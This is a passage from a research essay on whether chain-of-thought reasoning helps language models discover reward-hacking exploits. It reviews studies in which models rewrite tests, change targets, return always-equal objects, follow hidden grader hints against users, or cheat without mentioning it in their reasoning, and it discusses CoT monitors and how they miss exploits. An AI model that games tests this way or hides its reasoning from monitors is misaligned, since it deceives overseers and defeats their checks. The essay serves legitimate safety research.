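Most models in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) did not adopt an obvious exploit, even though they reasoned in writing. The models work on number puzzles, such as combining 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57, and the prompt tells them to write out their thinking first. Each model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can cheat by rewriting the test or changing the target number.

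Eight models went through reinforcement learning on these puzzles, in runs of up to 160,000 attempts. Only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzles.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the six honest models on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, a reasoning-trained OpenAI model. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, typically after failing to find an answer. When reinforcement learning resumed, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%. Llama 3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

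The cheating examples caused much of this change. When the researchers removed them from the fine-tuning data and retrained Qwen2.5-7B the same way, its cheating stayed near zero. In a separate test with 2,000 examples, they raised the share that showed cheating to 5%, 10% or 20%. Small models then learned to cheat too, and the 5% group was the slowest to start.

The puzzles show a bottleneck that a chain of thought did not remove, at least in models with up to eight billion parameters. They don't show whether the six honest models failed to notice the exploit or were not inclined to use it. Those models could also raise their scores honestly, which reduces how much cheating could add.

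Sample reasoning from the two kinds of cheating model suggests that their cheating has different origins. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's examples, tried several sums, wrote that its search had failed and decided to make the test accept anything. This reasoning is consistent with either planning the exploit or imitating o4-mini.

Qwen2.5-3B had learned to cheat without any examples. Given the same puzzle, it tried three sums, the last totalling 175. It wrote that the puzzle might contain an error and changed the target to 175. Its reasoning did not mention the test. This looks more like a failed honest attempt that happened to be rewarded than a plan to fool the grader, although the model did use its chain of thought to work out a sum that would match the new target. All of this model's exploits changed the target rather than rewriting the test.

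EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had similar trouble getting models to cheat. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The exploits range from inserting a particular string as a comment to altering the inputs the grader uses to compute the expected answers. Each problem includes a disguised hint from which a model could in principle deduce the exploit.

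Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit these flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The team tried many variations, including giving the models feedback on a first attempt. In one run, measured hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that overstates how much the models learned to hack, because many of the apparent hacks were real attempts at the task that had bugs but passed a weak test.

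EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 of 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in less than 5%, which suggests that Qwen could find many exploits but rarely tried to.

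Unwillingness may therefore have slowed the smaller Qwen models' learning as much as lack of ability. This makes no difference to selection, since an exploit that a model could find but never tries earns no reward. EleutherAI does not say whether its Qwen models reasoned before they answered, so the result can't support either claim about written reasoning.

### Using an exploit before recognising it

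Larger models with a chain of thought have found exploits that nobody showed them. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on competition programming problems. The model saw each problem but not the tests. The test program had three flaws, one of which allowed an early exit. By the end of training, about 65% of the model's attempts passed the flawed tests but failed the proper ones.

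On average, signs that the model could reason about exploits increased before cheating became frequent, which fits the claim that reasoning lets models find exploits. However, in one sorting task that Beigi and colleagues followed through training, the model used an exploit before it recognised it as one. At step 20 it sorted the list honestly. At step 40 it returned an object programmed to equal anything, and its reasoning treated this as a proper solution. By step 140 it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it.

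The chain of thought at step 40 described how the object worked, so it may have helped the model build the trick. The model worked out only later that passing the test no longer meant the solution was correct. Premise 4 of the argument from reasoning assumes that a model works this out before it finds the exploit. The experiment had no comparison group without a chain of thought, so it can't show whether the model would have found the trick anyway.

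*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested models in four games with built-in flaws and describes two ways that models came to exploit them. According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models came across some exploits by chance, and reward then made them common. In one game, for example, a model reported whether its own answers were correct, and when audits were rare it learned to report that they always were. In another, a summary's score depended on how many words and phrases it shared with a reference text. Copying phrases raised the score from the start, so the model didn't have to discover anything unusual.

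Both routes are cases of selection, and neither requires a long plan. Some models in the study had learned to write a chain of thought and others had not, but the two groups also differed in their earlier training, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of reasoning.

### The missing experiment

To separate the two claims, researchers would have to train one model with and without a chain of thought, on the same flawed tasks and for the same number of attempts. The small experiment in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* comes close, but it tested a flaw that a model could find without reasoning in writing. The comparison needs some flaws that a model might be unable to find that way.

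Much of what this experiment needs already exists. Qwen3-4B can run with thinking on or off, and Wong and colleagues have released their environment and suggest trying it with reasoning models. Someone would still have to build a set of flaws that differ only in how many dependent steps it takes to exploit them, from one to perhaps eight, with no reward for partial progress. Each flaw would need its own training runs, because a model could otherwise settle on an easy exploit before finding a hard one.

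Researchers could measure how much reasoning raises the chance of a long exploit by sampling a model about a million times with thinking on and a million times with thinking off, without any training. Deng and colleagues took a sample of that size from their starting model, with 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems. An exploit with a chance of 1 in 100,000 would turn up about ten times in such a sample. Training runs would then show whether selection can make up the difference when thinking is off.

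A third group of training runs could separate finding an exploit from carrying it out. The model in these runs would train without a chain of thought, after fine-tuning on just enough examples of the exploit, showing only the finished code, to use it as often as the reasoning group does at the start. If this group then learned the exploit as quickly as the reasoning group, reasoning would have mattered mainly as a source of first examples. If it learned more slowly, reasoning would also be helping the model use the exploit on new problems.

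The group without a chain of thought might start to reason anyway. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for correct final answers made its responses more like those it gives in thinking mode. Even a single training update had this effect on Qwen3-8B. Researchers would therefore have to limit the answers to code, remove the comments and check whether any reasoning remained.

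A short experiment could make reasoning look more necessary than it is. With the settings that Wong and colleagues used, a run has 51,200 attempts, which is probably too few for the four-choice exploit from the earlier worked example to appear without reasoning. The results should also include a comparison at equal compute, since attempts with a chain of thought use more of it.

Onset timing varies so much that each condition would need about ten runs. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs to estimate the typical onset in five others with identical settings, their estimates were off by 24% on average. Their runs with the 4-billion-parameter model took about 49 GPU hours each. At that rate, testing five flaws, with two groups of ten runs for each, would take about 4,900 GPU hours, plus the extra time for long reasoning, compared with about 9,000 for their own data set.

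Finally, the logs would have to record finding an exploit separately from using it, as *CheatBench* does.

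## Whether the exploit depends on the written reasoning

Two models can use the same exploit after writing very different reasoning. In the leap-year task, one model might write that the failing test requires 29 days for February 1900 but its function returns 28, then add a line for that month. Another might write three paragraphs about calendar rules, then add the same line without mentioning the test. The first model might have missed the exploit without its reasoning, but the second would probably have used it anyway.

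*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls the second pattern silent reward hacking. In its example, a model asked to repair buggy code submits a lookup table that passes the visible tests, while its chain of thought describes a genuine analysis of the bug.

Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. The claim that reasoning lets models find exploits they would otherwise miss is instead about whether the model needed the text. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that says a multiplication came to it in a dream, when it came from a clue in the prompt, and then works out the answer in writing. The dream is false, but the model may still have needed the written arithmetic. A model may also openly describe an exploit that it could have used without writing anything.

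### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers can test whether a model needed its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* to detect exploits that models don't mention. They cut a finished chain of thought at several points, forced an answer at each one, and measured the average reward of these answers. A model that honestly solves a hard problem usually earns the reward only near the end of its reasoning, while one that copies a leaked answer can earn it almost from the start.

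The detector's score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the reasoning kept. If the forced answers always fail until 80% of the reasoning is kept and always succeed after that, the score is 0.2. If they succeed 90% of the time wherever the reasoning is cut off, the score is 0.9, and most of the reasoning contributed little to the reward. A response looks suspicious if it scores higher than the model's average before training.

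The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on maths and coding problems with planted flaws. One flaw was that a maths problem's ID number was also its correct answer. To confirm that a model relied on this number, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. One chain of thought looked like ordinary working, with an early mistake that the model later corrected. But when the researchers cut it off before the correction, the model already gave the leaked answer.

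One study compared cutting a model's reasoning short, as a way to detect exploits, with having a larger model read the reasoning for signs of cheating. It measured both with the F1 score, which is 1 when a detector misses no exploits and raises no false alarms. For a model with three billion parameters, cutting the reasoning short scored almost 1 on maths, while the larger model scored about 0.7. On code, cutting the reasoning short scored about 0.6, and the larger model scored less than 0.1. The coding prompt contained a solution and told the model not to cheat, and to say so if it did, but the model's reasoning usually looked like an honest derivation.

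Two other flaws took hardly any reasoning to exploit. When the maths grader accepted any negative number, models worked through the problem as usual and put a minus sign in front of the result. When the code grader accepted any program containing the word "else", the smallest model skipped its chain of thought. These cases support the selection claim, at least for very simple exploits.

An answer that is fixed early may still have depended on some of the written reasoning. If the model's first sentence says that the ID number looks like a solution, the model may need that sentence and nothing after it. Only cutting the reasoning before its first word rules this out. The method also can't show how the exploit first arose.

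### Harder hints take longer to learn

Wang and colleagues also varied how much work an exploit took. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems whose prompts contained the answer, either in plain form or as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12. The harder versions took one, two or three inferential steps, or hops.

With the plain answer, the model earned nearly the full reward within a few training steps. Each extra hop delayed this further, but all four runs were earning close to the maximum by the end. Selection would produce this pattern if extra hops made the exploit rarer at first but still common enough for training to reinforce.

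The model could write a chain of thought in all four runs, so the result doesn't show that it needed to write out the hops. It may have been able to follow three hops in one forward pass, since a Qwen model of the same size learned to trace three links on the star graphs. The experiment also varied the effort of using the exploit more than the difficulty of finding it. The answer was always in the prompt, so the model never had to search for a flaw or work out how the grader behaved.

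The difficulty of the hint affected what the model wrote. A 72-billion-parameter model reading the reasoning could detect the exploit when the hint took several steps to work out, but it often missed the exploit when the hint was a plain answer or when the flaw rewarded negative numbers. Wang and colleagues observed that the monitored model wrote out the hint's calculation when the hint required one. *Unspoken Hints* reports a similar pattern, in which models frequently referred to hints given as equations but often adopted plain answers without mentioning them.

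### Exploits that models don't mention

The best-known evidence that written reasoning can omit what a model relied on comes from Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers put hints into questions and checked whether models that used them said so in their reasoning. The models disclosed the hints in well under 20% of cases, as summarised in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). Reinforcement learning on final answers raised the disclosure rate at first, but The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that it levelled off at 28% on one benchmark and 20% on another. When models learned to exploit flawed scoring, for example by choosing a wrong answer that earned the reward, they disclosed it in fewer than 2% of cases.

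These hints were very easy to use. One was a piece of code, supposedly the grader's, that accepted only the answer "A". METR tested whether models could work out what such hints meant without any reasoning. On the three of Anthropic's hints that it tried, including this code, every model was at least 99% confident of the right answer. The models didn't need to write about these hints to use them, so the lack of any mention can't show how they would behave with an exploit that takes real work.

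METR then created clues that took more work, such as a brainteaser inside an email exchange. It paired them with maths questions that the models couldn't otherwise solve, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. In 21,272 attempts, the clue was too complex for the model to use without a chain of thought. METR found only three in which the model might have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue.

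This is partly to be expected, because a model that can't decode a clue in one pass has to do some of the work in its text. METR also showed that the models did this work in readable form. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make models use them. METR acknowledges that the prompt may also have made models mention the clues more often.

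In *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* (2026), Dhoot tested 11 models from six families with wrong hints and no such prompt. All of them silently followed simple hints more often than they chose the same wrong answers without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. It was at most 5 points with hints that had to be decoded.

Dhoot notes that the models might have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't decode them or because they weren't inclined to. A second experiment suggests they weren't inclined to, since nearly all the models could decode nearly all the hints when allowed to reason. If so, the extra work of decoding reduced how often the models used the hints more than it reduced their ability to use them.

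The second experiment also measured how much each model needed its reasoning, by subtracting its accuracy when forced to answer immediately from its accuracy with a chain of thought. Most models needed to write out their work to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Even when models could decode a hint without writing, they followed it silently in no more than 30% of cases. So if a model describes an exploit in its chain of thought, that is weak evidence that it needed to write the exploit out.

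How often models fail to mention a hint also depends on how researchers measure it. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, from Redwood Research, repeated Anthropic's hint test on 30 models. DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had found, and it appeared to acknowledge them more often when it did. The choice of judge may explain part of the difference in acknowledgment, since Claude 3 Opus found far fewer acknowledgments than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same transcripts. The newest GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them, but these models show only a summary of their reasoning, and the full text might mention the hints.

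Training can also make models less open about cheating. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for stating an intention to cheat reduced its cheating somewhat, but almost none of the remaining cheating showed in its reasoning. This result doesn't show whether the cheating depended on written reasoning, because the model might have kept planning in less obvious words or no longer needed a plan.

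### When training leaves the reasoning unused

Training that rewards only the final answer does not guarantee that the model will use its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this on 40 kinds of puzzle in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. The puzzles did not involve exploits, but selection pressure works the same way on them.

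Like Wang and colleagues, they cut the reasoning short, but they measured the probability of the model's final answer instead of the reward. Let p_k be this probability after the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. The causal importance of the reasoning is

(1/T) × the sum of JS(p_k, p_T) over all k from 1 to T,

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. A score near zero means that the model's answer was almost the same wherever the researchers cut the reasoning.

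Training Qwen2.5-3B lowered this score on 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 tasks ended below 0.1. The score is an average over the whole chain of thought, so it can be low even when a short step at the beginning decides the answer. If the answer is settled after the first 5% of the tokens, the other 95% add nothing to the score, which cannot exceed about 0.05.

To address this problem, Yu and colleagues did a second set of training runs with the same model and settings, but made the model answer immediately. On tasks where the reasoning had little causal importance and another model couldn't recover the answer from it, the model trained without reasoning did about as well as the one trained with it, ending five percentage points ahead on average. On the other tasks, the model trained with reasoning ended 18 points ahead.

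This experiment is close to the one missing from the debate about exploits, but it tested legitimate tasks rather than exploits. It suggests that written reasoning makes a large difference to what training can achieve on some tasks and none on others. The same could be true of exploits. Written reasoning might make no difference for an exploit as simple as the word "else", but a large difference for a flaw buried in 20 function calls.

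Better reasoning could help with a task even if a model's current reasoning has low causal importance. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which the model's reasoning had almost no effect and fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning from o3-mini, without the answers. They then repeated the reinforcement learning. With 64 or more examples, the causal importance rose from about 0.05 to 0.4. Accuracy, which had stalled at about 30%, reached between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. The model had been unable to reason usefully about these tasks before the fine-tuning. Similarly, a weak model's reasoning might contribute nothing to finding an exploit that a model with better reasoning could work out.

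Models can also learn an exploit faster when they write a chain of thought, even if they could not have worked out the exploit by reasoning. The small experiment in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* gave Llama-3.1-8B a hidden bonus for using the word "absolutely". The table shows the share of attempts containing the word.

| Training step | Without a chain of thought | With a chain of thought |
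|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The model with a chain of thought took the lead even though it used the word less often at the start. As in Prime Intellect's experiment, the prompt didn't mention the bonus, so reasoning about the grader can't explain the lead. Chance may explain part of it, since onset times also varied widely between Deng and colleagues' identical runs. Faster learning with a chain of thought also doesn't prove that the model found the exploit by deliberating.

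### Learning to cheat from honest solutions

Reasoning about an exploit can make a model more likely to cheat later, even if it decides against cheating at the time. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* uses coding problems that each include one wrong test, as the leap-year task does. The researchers first told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. It special-cased them in 28% of its solutions.

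They then discarded every solution that cheated and checked the rest by hand, which left 146 honest ones. They removed the instruction to cheat from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions and their reasoning. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before. When the instruction stayed in the training prompts, fine-tuning made it cheat less.

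The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the honest solutions. The model mentioned the tests in half of these chains of thought, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and recognised that one was wrong in 20%. In some, it considered a workaround but then wrote the correct function. Fine-tuning without the original instruction taught the model to think this way unprompted. A comment on the post suggests that training changed the model's reasoning more than its answers, and that the model then tended to act in line with its reasoning.

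In the earlier calculation, reinforcement learning made planning more common only if plans raised the score. Here, the model learned to think about cheating by imitating examples that contained such thinking but no exploits. If the researchers' explanation is right, the content of the reasoning still affected the exploit rate.

Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs through subtle patterns unrelated to their meaning. This works mainly between copies of the same model, so the team also fine-tuned other models on the data. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did after training with the instruction left in. Subliminal learning therefore probably can't explain the whole effect, though it may have added to it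 in GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers did not train a model on the code without the reasoning. If that also increased cheating, the chain of thought would not be the cause. They also used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and they say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. They worry more broadly that any training that makes a model think more about exploits could make it use them more, even if the grader never rewards one.

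### What silence can mean

A model may have deliberated about an exploit even if its written reasoning doesn't mention it. The omission has at least three possible explanations, and only one of them implies that the model didn't need to deliberate.

The exploit may be simple enough for a model to find in a single forward pass, without written reasoning. This probably accounts for many of the cases in Anthropic's study where a model didn't mention the clue it used, because the models METR tested understood the same kinds of clue immediately. The examples of the minus sign and the word "else" also fit this explanation.

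Alternatively, the exploit may have begun as a written plan and become a habit that no longer needs one. There is little direct evidence of this change. The reasoning's causal importance fell in the puzzle experiment, but on the tasks where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and uninformative, the model learned about as well without ever reasoning, so it probably hadn't needed a plan even at the start.

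The reasoning may also contribute to the exploit without naming it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave hints to three small Llama and Gemma models. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention the hint. They then replaced this reasoning with three dots. When the hint was a professor's supposed opinion, this changed one Llama model's answer in about 20% to 40% of cases, so the reasoning had affected those answers without mentioning the hint. For the other two models, the answer generally changed in less than 20% of cases.

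Zaman and Srivastava also separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. They found that even a hint the reasoning never mentions can act partly through the text. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that this happens because a model makes many small choices as it reasons, and information it doesn't mention can influence each one while the text still looks plausible. For example, a model that has seen the grader's code might keep raising doubts about every answer except the rewarded one.

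Another of their tests is less convincing. When they sampled the Gemma model repeatedly with the professor's opinion as the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 answers mentioned it was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that a single chain of thought is often just incomplete. But if each answer had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 89% of the time. The result shows that the model sometimes mentions the hint, but it doesn't show how the model reached the answers that left it out. With two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference.

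Researchers could tell the three explanations apart by making the model answer without reasoning, both when the exploit first appears and at the end of training.

| Reason for the silence | Trained model without reasoning | Model without reasoning when the exploit first appeared | Reasoning when the exploit first appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow exploit | Uses the exploit | Could already use it | May never mention it |
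| Habit that began as a plan | Uses the exploit | Could rarely or never use it | Describes it |
| Reasoning that helps without naming the exploit | Uses it less often | Uses it less often, if at all | Leaves it out |

A shallow exploit and a habit look the same in the finished model. To tell them apart, researchers need copies of the model saved early in training and the reasoning it wrote at the time.

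## Reasoning about the grader

Premise 4 of the argument from reasoning was that a chain of thought lets a model work out what its grader checks. Much of the evidence on this premise comes from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Later checkpoints tend to think about their graders more than earlier ones, and to act on those thoughts more, but it is less clear that they need to write the thoughts down.

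### What a guess about the grader adds

In the leap-year task, the early exit works because only the closing signal counts toward the score. A model that knows this can derive several exploits, such as ending the test program early, overwriting the tests with empty ones, or returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. It can also skip ideas that wouldn't work, such as printing a message that all the tests passed. A model that didn't know this would have to try unusual programs more or less at random until one scored.

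In the earlier worked example, the model found the four-choice exploit once in 160,000 attempts without reasoning. Suppose two of the choices depend on knowing what the script rewards, and guessing this correctly raises the chance of getting each one right from one in 20 to one half. The model then finds the exploit once in 1,600 attempts. Even if it guesses correctly only one time in ten and never finds the exploit otherwise, it succeeds about ten times as often as it did without reasoning.

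A model that reasons about the grader can also adapt when the grader changes. If the developers changed the script to require a line reporting ten passed tests, a model with a fixed habit of exiting early would score 0, while one that read the new script could print the line before exiting.

Grader modelling means representing how the grader works. A model might do this internally, without writing out its reasoning, especially when the grading script is short and familiar. Evidence that models represent their graders therefore doesn't show that they need to reason step by step about them.

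### Metagaming during o3's training

In tabletop games, a player who uses knowledge from outside the game to choose a move is metagaming. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the word for models that reason about scoring or oversight outside the task's scenario. In one test, a model given an unsolvable programming task considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work, and whether they would detect its workaround for the requirements.

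Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a stretch of o3's capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Metagaming in the chain of thought rose on alignment tests, which check whether a model misbehaves, and on OpenAI's internal sets of hard engineering problems. One kind of metagaming, remarking that the task looked like a test of alignment, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on the alignment tests but stayed at zero on the engineering problems, so the model had not simply learned to call everything a test.

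In one alignment test, the model records readings that exceed a limit and can falsify them to avoid a penalty. Its metagaming, or reasoning about how it might be scored or monitored, rose steadily through training while the total number of reasoning tokens stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

The incentives in a task also affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In another test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would block its deployment. Over training, it reasoned more and more about being in an evaluation. When they told it that scoring below the threshold would block deployment, this reasoning did not increase, although both versions stated that this was an evaluation.

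The rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed across all training tasks stayed very low as metagaming spread. If metagaming had spread because it led to exploits, successful exploits should have become common too. Undetected exploits could explain some of the discrepancy, but reasoning about the grader may also help models do tasks legitimately. For example, reasoning about what the hidden tests cover might lead a model to write a better program by handling empty inputs.

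The earlier formula for planning also applies to thinking about the grader, so training encourages such thoughts in proportion to how much they raise the success rate. Suppose guessing at the hidden tests raises honest success from 55% to 60%. That gain of five percentage points is about 13 times the gain from a plan that yields an exploit once in 256 attempts. Training could therefore teach a model to think about its grader well before it finds anything to exploit, much as the hide-and-seek agents learned to use ramps before learning to surf on boxes. OpenAI likewise suspects that metagaming is broadly useful for earning reward.

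Training seems to have changed how often the model thought about being evaluated more than how well it could recognise an evaluation. Over the same period, the model did not become significantly more accurate when researchers asked it afterwards whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. More metagaming did not consistently come with more misbehaviour. In a test where the model could falsify its answers to a safety survey, it considered more kinds of oversight as training went on, but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

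### Following a disguised hint

A companion post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, isolates the behaviour in a much simpler task. The user asks for, for example, an even number, but the prompt also contains a stray block of data indicating that an odd number will be rewarded. A model that returns an odd number has followed the hint instead of the instruction. The late checkpoint did this more often than the early checkpoint or the finished o3, regardless of how the researchers worded the instructions.

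To check whether the model used the hint only because it was so conspicuous, the researchers renamed the field that held it. Over training, the model increasingly followed the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade", but did not follow it when the field was called "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to what the hint meant.

The researchers then disguised the hint in brainfuck, a programming language that uses only eight punctuation marks. Their program prints a formula that sets the reward to the remainder when the answer is divided by two, so odd numbers earn 1 and even numbers earn 0. It stores each character as a difference from the one before, so decoding it by hand requires counting long rows of plus and minus signs and keeping a running total through nearly 20 characters. The late checkpoint did this in its chain of thought, without running the program, and then followed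 the hint.

This is probably the published experiment that best matches premise 4. The model used written reasoning to find out what the grader rewarded, then acted on it against the user's request. It would probably have struggled to decode the hint without writing, although the post gives no results with reasoning turned off. Once the model knew the rule, exploiting it took no skill. A real grader's flaw doesn't usually come as a formula, and a model that finds one may still have to work out how to trigger it.

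Reasoning also helped the model dismiss objections. When prompts stated that following the hint would be misaligned and that the developers didn't want it, the late checkpoint still sometimes followed it. It did so even when a note said an audit was almost certain. When another note warned that a human would review its reasoning, it sometimes concluded the warning was a bluff because nobody could read so much data. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers argues that the model's reasoning is convoluted enough to fit almost any account of its motives.

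### The grader gap

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a test of grader modelling that depends on what a model does instead of what it writes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how its behaviour changed. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

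For the test, the researchers fine-tune two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and training manuals. One copy's documents describe users who prefer ordinary loops and a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Neither set shows a model acting on the preferences, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then solve the same programming problems.

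Let R be the share of answers that contain a particular feature, such as comprehensions. The grader gap is

R(grader wants the feature, users want its opposite) − R(grader wants its opposite, users want the feature).

If 70% of the first copy's answers use comprehensions and 30% of the second copy's do, the grader gap is 40 percentage points. A model that ignored both parties, or gave them equal weight, would have a gap of zero, and one that gave users more weight would have a negative gap.

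The researchers included the opposing party because an earlier version without one failed. When the documents described only one party's preference, the models often assumed that others shared it. A model that seemed to adopt comprehensions because the grader rewards them might therefore have been trying to please users. Giving the grader and users opposing preferences forces the model to choose between them.

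Højmark and colleagues compare checkpoints using log-odds, the logarithm of R/(1 − R), because percentages close to 0 or 100 have little room to change. On this scale, the difference between 98% and 90% is 1.69, the same as the difference between 70% and 30%.

They tested four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training on 14 sets of coding tasks, using three neutral style choices. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the model had become more sensitive to the grader in particular. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

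A second version of the test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
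|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was far more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite.

Højmark and colleagues found that longer reasoning could not account for the growing gap on matters of style. The later checkpoint still had a larger gap when they compared answers with chains of thought of similar length. Later checkpoints mentioned the invented preferences more often, with the share of the longest chains of thought that did so rising from about 1% to about 11% on ten of the 14 sets of tasks. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, although very few of the early checkpoint's answers qualified.

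The results come from a single training run. When the researchers tried the method on models they had trained to please one particular party, it usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The test also does not require the models to discover anything, because the documents supply the belief about the grader. In terms of the earlier product F × U, it measures something like U, the willingness to use knowledge about the grader, and provides little evidence about F, the chance of finding an exploit. A model that cares more about its grader may look harder for flaws, but the test does not show whether it does.

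### A narrow trick or a general disposition

A model that cheats may have learned only a narrow trick. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that marks every difficult test as one to skip, which it could do by habit, without any thought of a grader. A reward-seeking model has a more general disposition and would change its behaviour whenever it came to believe that the grader rewarded something else. The same team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), stresses that cheating and reward-seeking do not imply each other. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

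Only a model with the general disposition would adapt to a new grader, as in the example of the changed script. The claim that reasoning lets models find exploits they would otherwise miss is mainly about that kind of model, whereas selection could produce either kind.

To see which kind reward-hacking training produces, the team ran its test on two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The documents about coding style mentioned no exploits, so a model that had only learned to edit tests should have responded to them much as it did before the reward-hacking training.

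On a set of short Python tasks, the grader gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. These figures are averages over the three opposing parties. They fit Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly.

After learning to edit tests, gpt-oss-120b gave more weight to a grader's preferences about loops, which suggests a general disposition to satisfy graders. But the comparison was with the original model, not with one that had received the same amount of reinforcement learning on sound tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning might account for some of the increase, since o3's gap also grew during training in which OpenAI observed very little successful hacking. Matching a grader's preferences is also much easier than finding a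 flaw in a grader, so the larger gap doesn't show that gpt-oss-120b had become better at discovering exploits.

### Models that know more than they exploit

Beigi and colleagues measured knowledge of the grader more directly in their experiment on competition programming problems whose tests had three flaws. They call this knowledge PRIME, short for "proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation". Its three parts are judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether imperfect tests would accept it, and naming the mechanism that could let a wrong solution pass.

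At each checkpoint, the model was given a fixed set of cheating solutions and answered three questions about each one, one per part. Two other models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The overall PRIME score is the share of cheating solutions for which all three answers scored at least 4.

Averaged over the main training run, the three parts appeared in order. Judgments of correctness passed a set threshold at about step 27, predictions about the tests at about step 47, and explanations of the mechanism at about step 103. Cheating became frequent only at about step 164. The score also helped predict later cheating. Among checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time, those with high scores went on to cheat 37% of the time after 20 more steps, compared with 5% for those with low scores.

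As in the sorting task described earlier, the model knew what the tests accept before it cheated often, but not necessarily before it first cheated. It could have learned this from rare exploits it stumbled on, and then used the knowledge to cheat more often.

The researchers repeated the training with models of different sizes and families.

| Model | PRIME score after training | Share of answers that cheated |
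|---|---|---|
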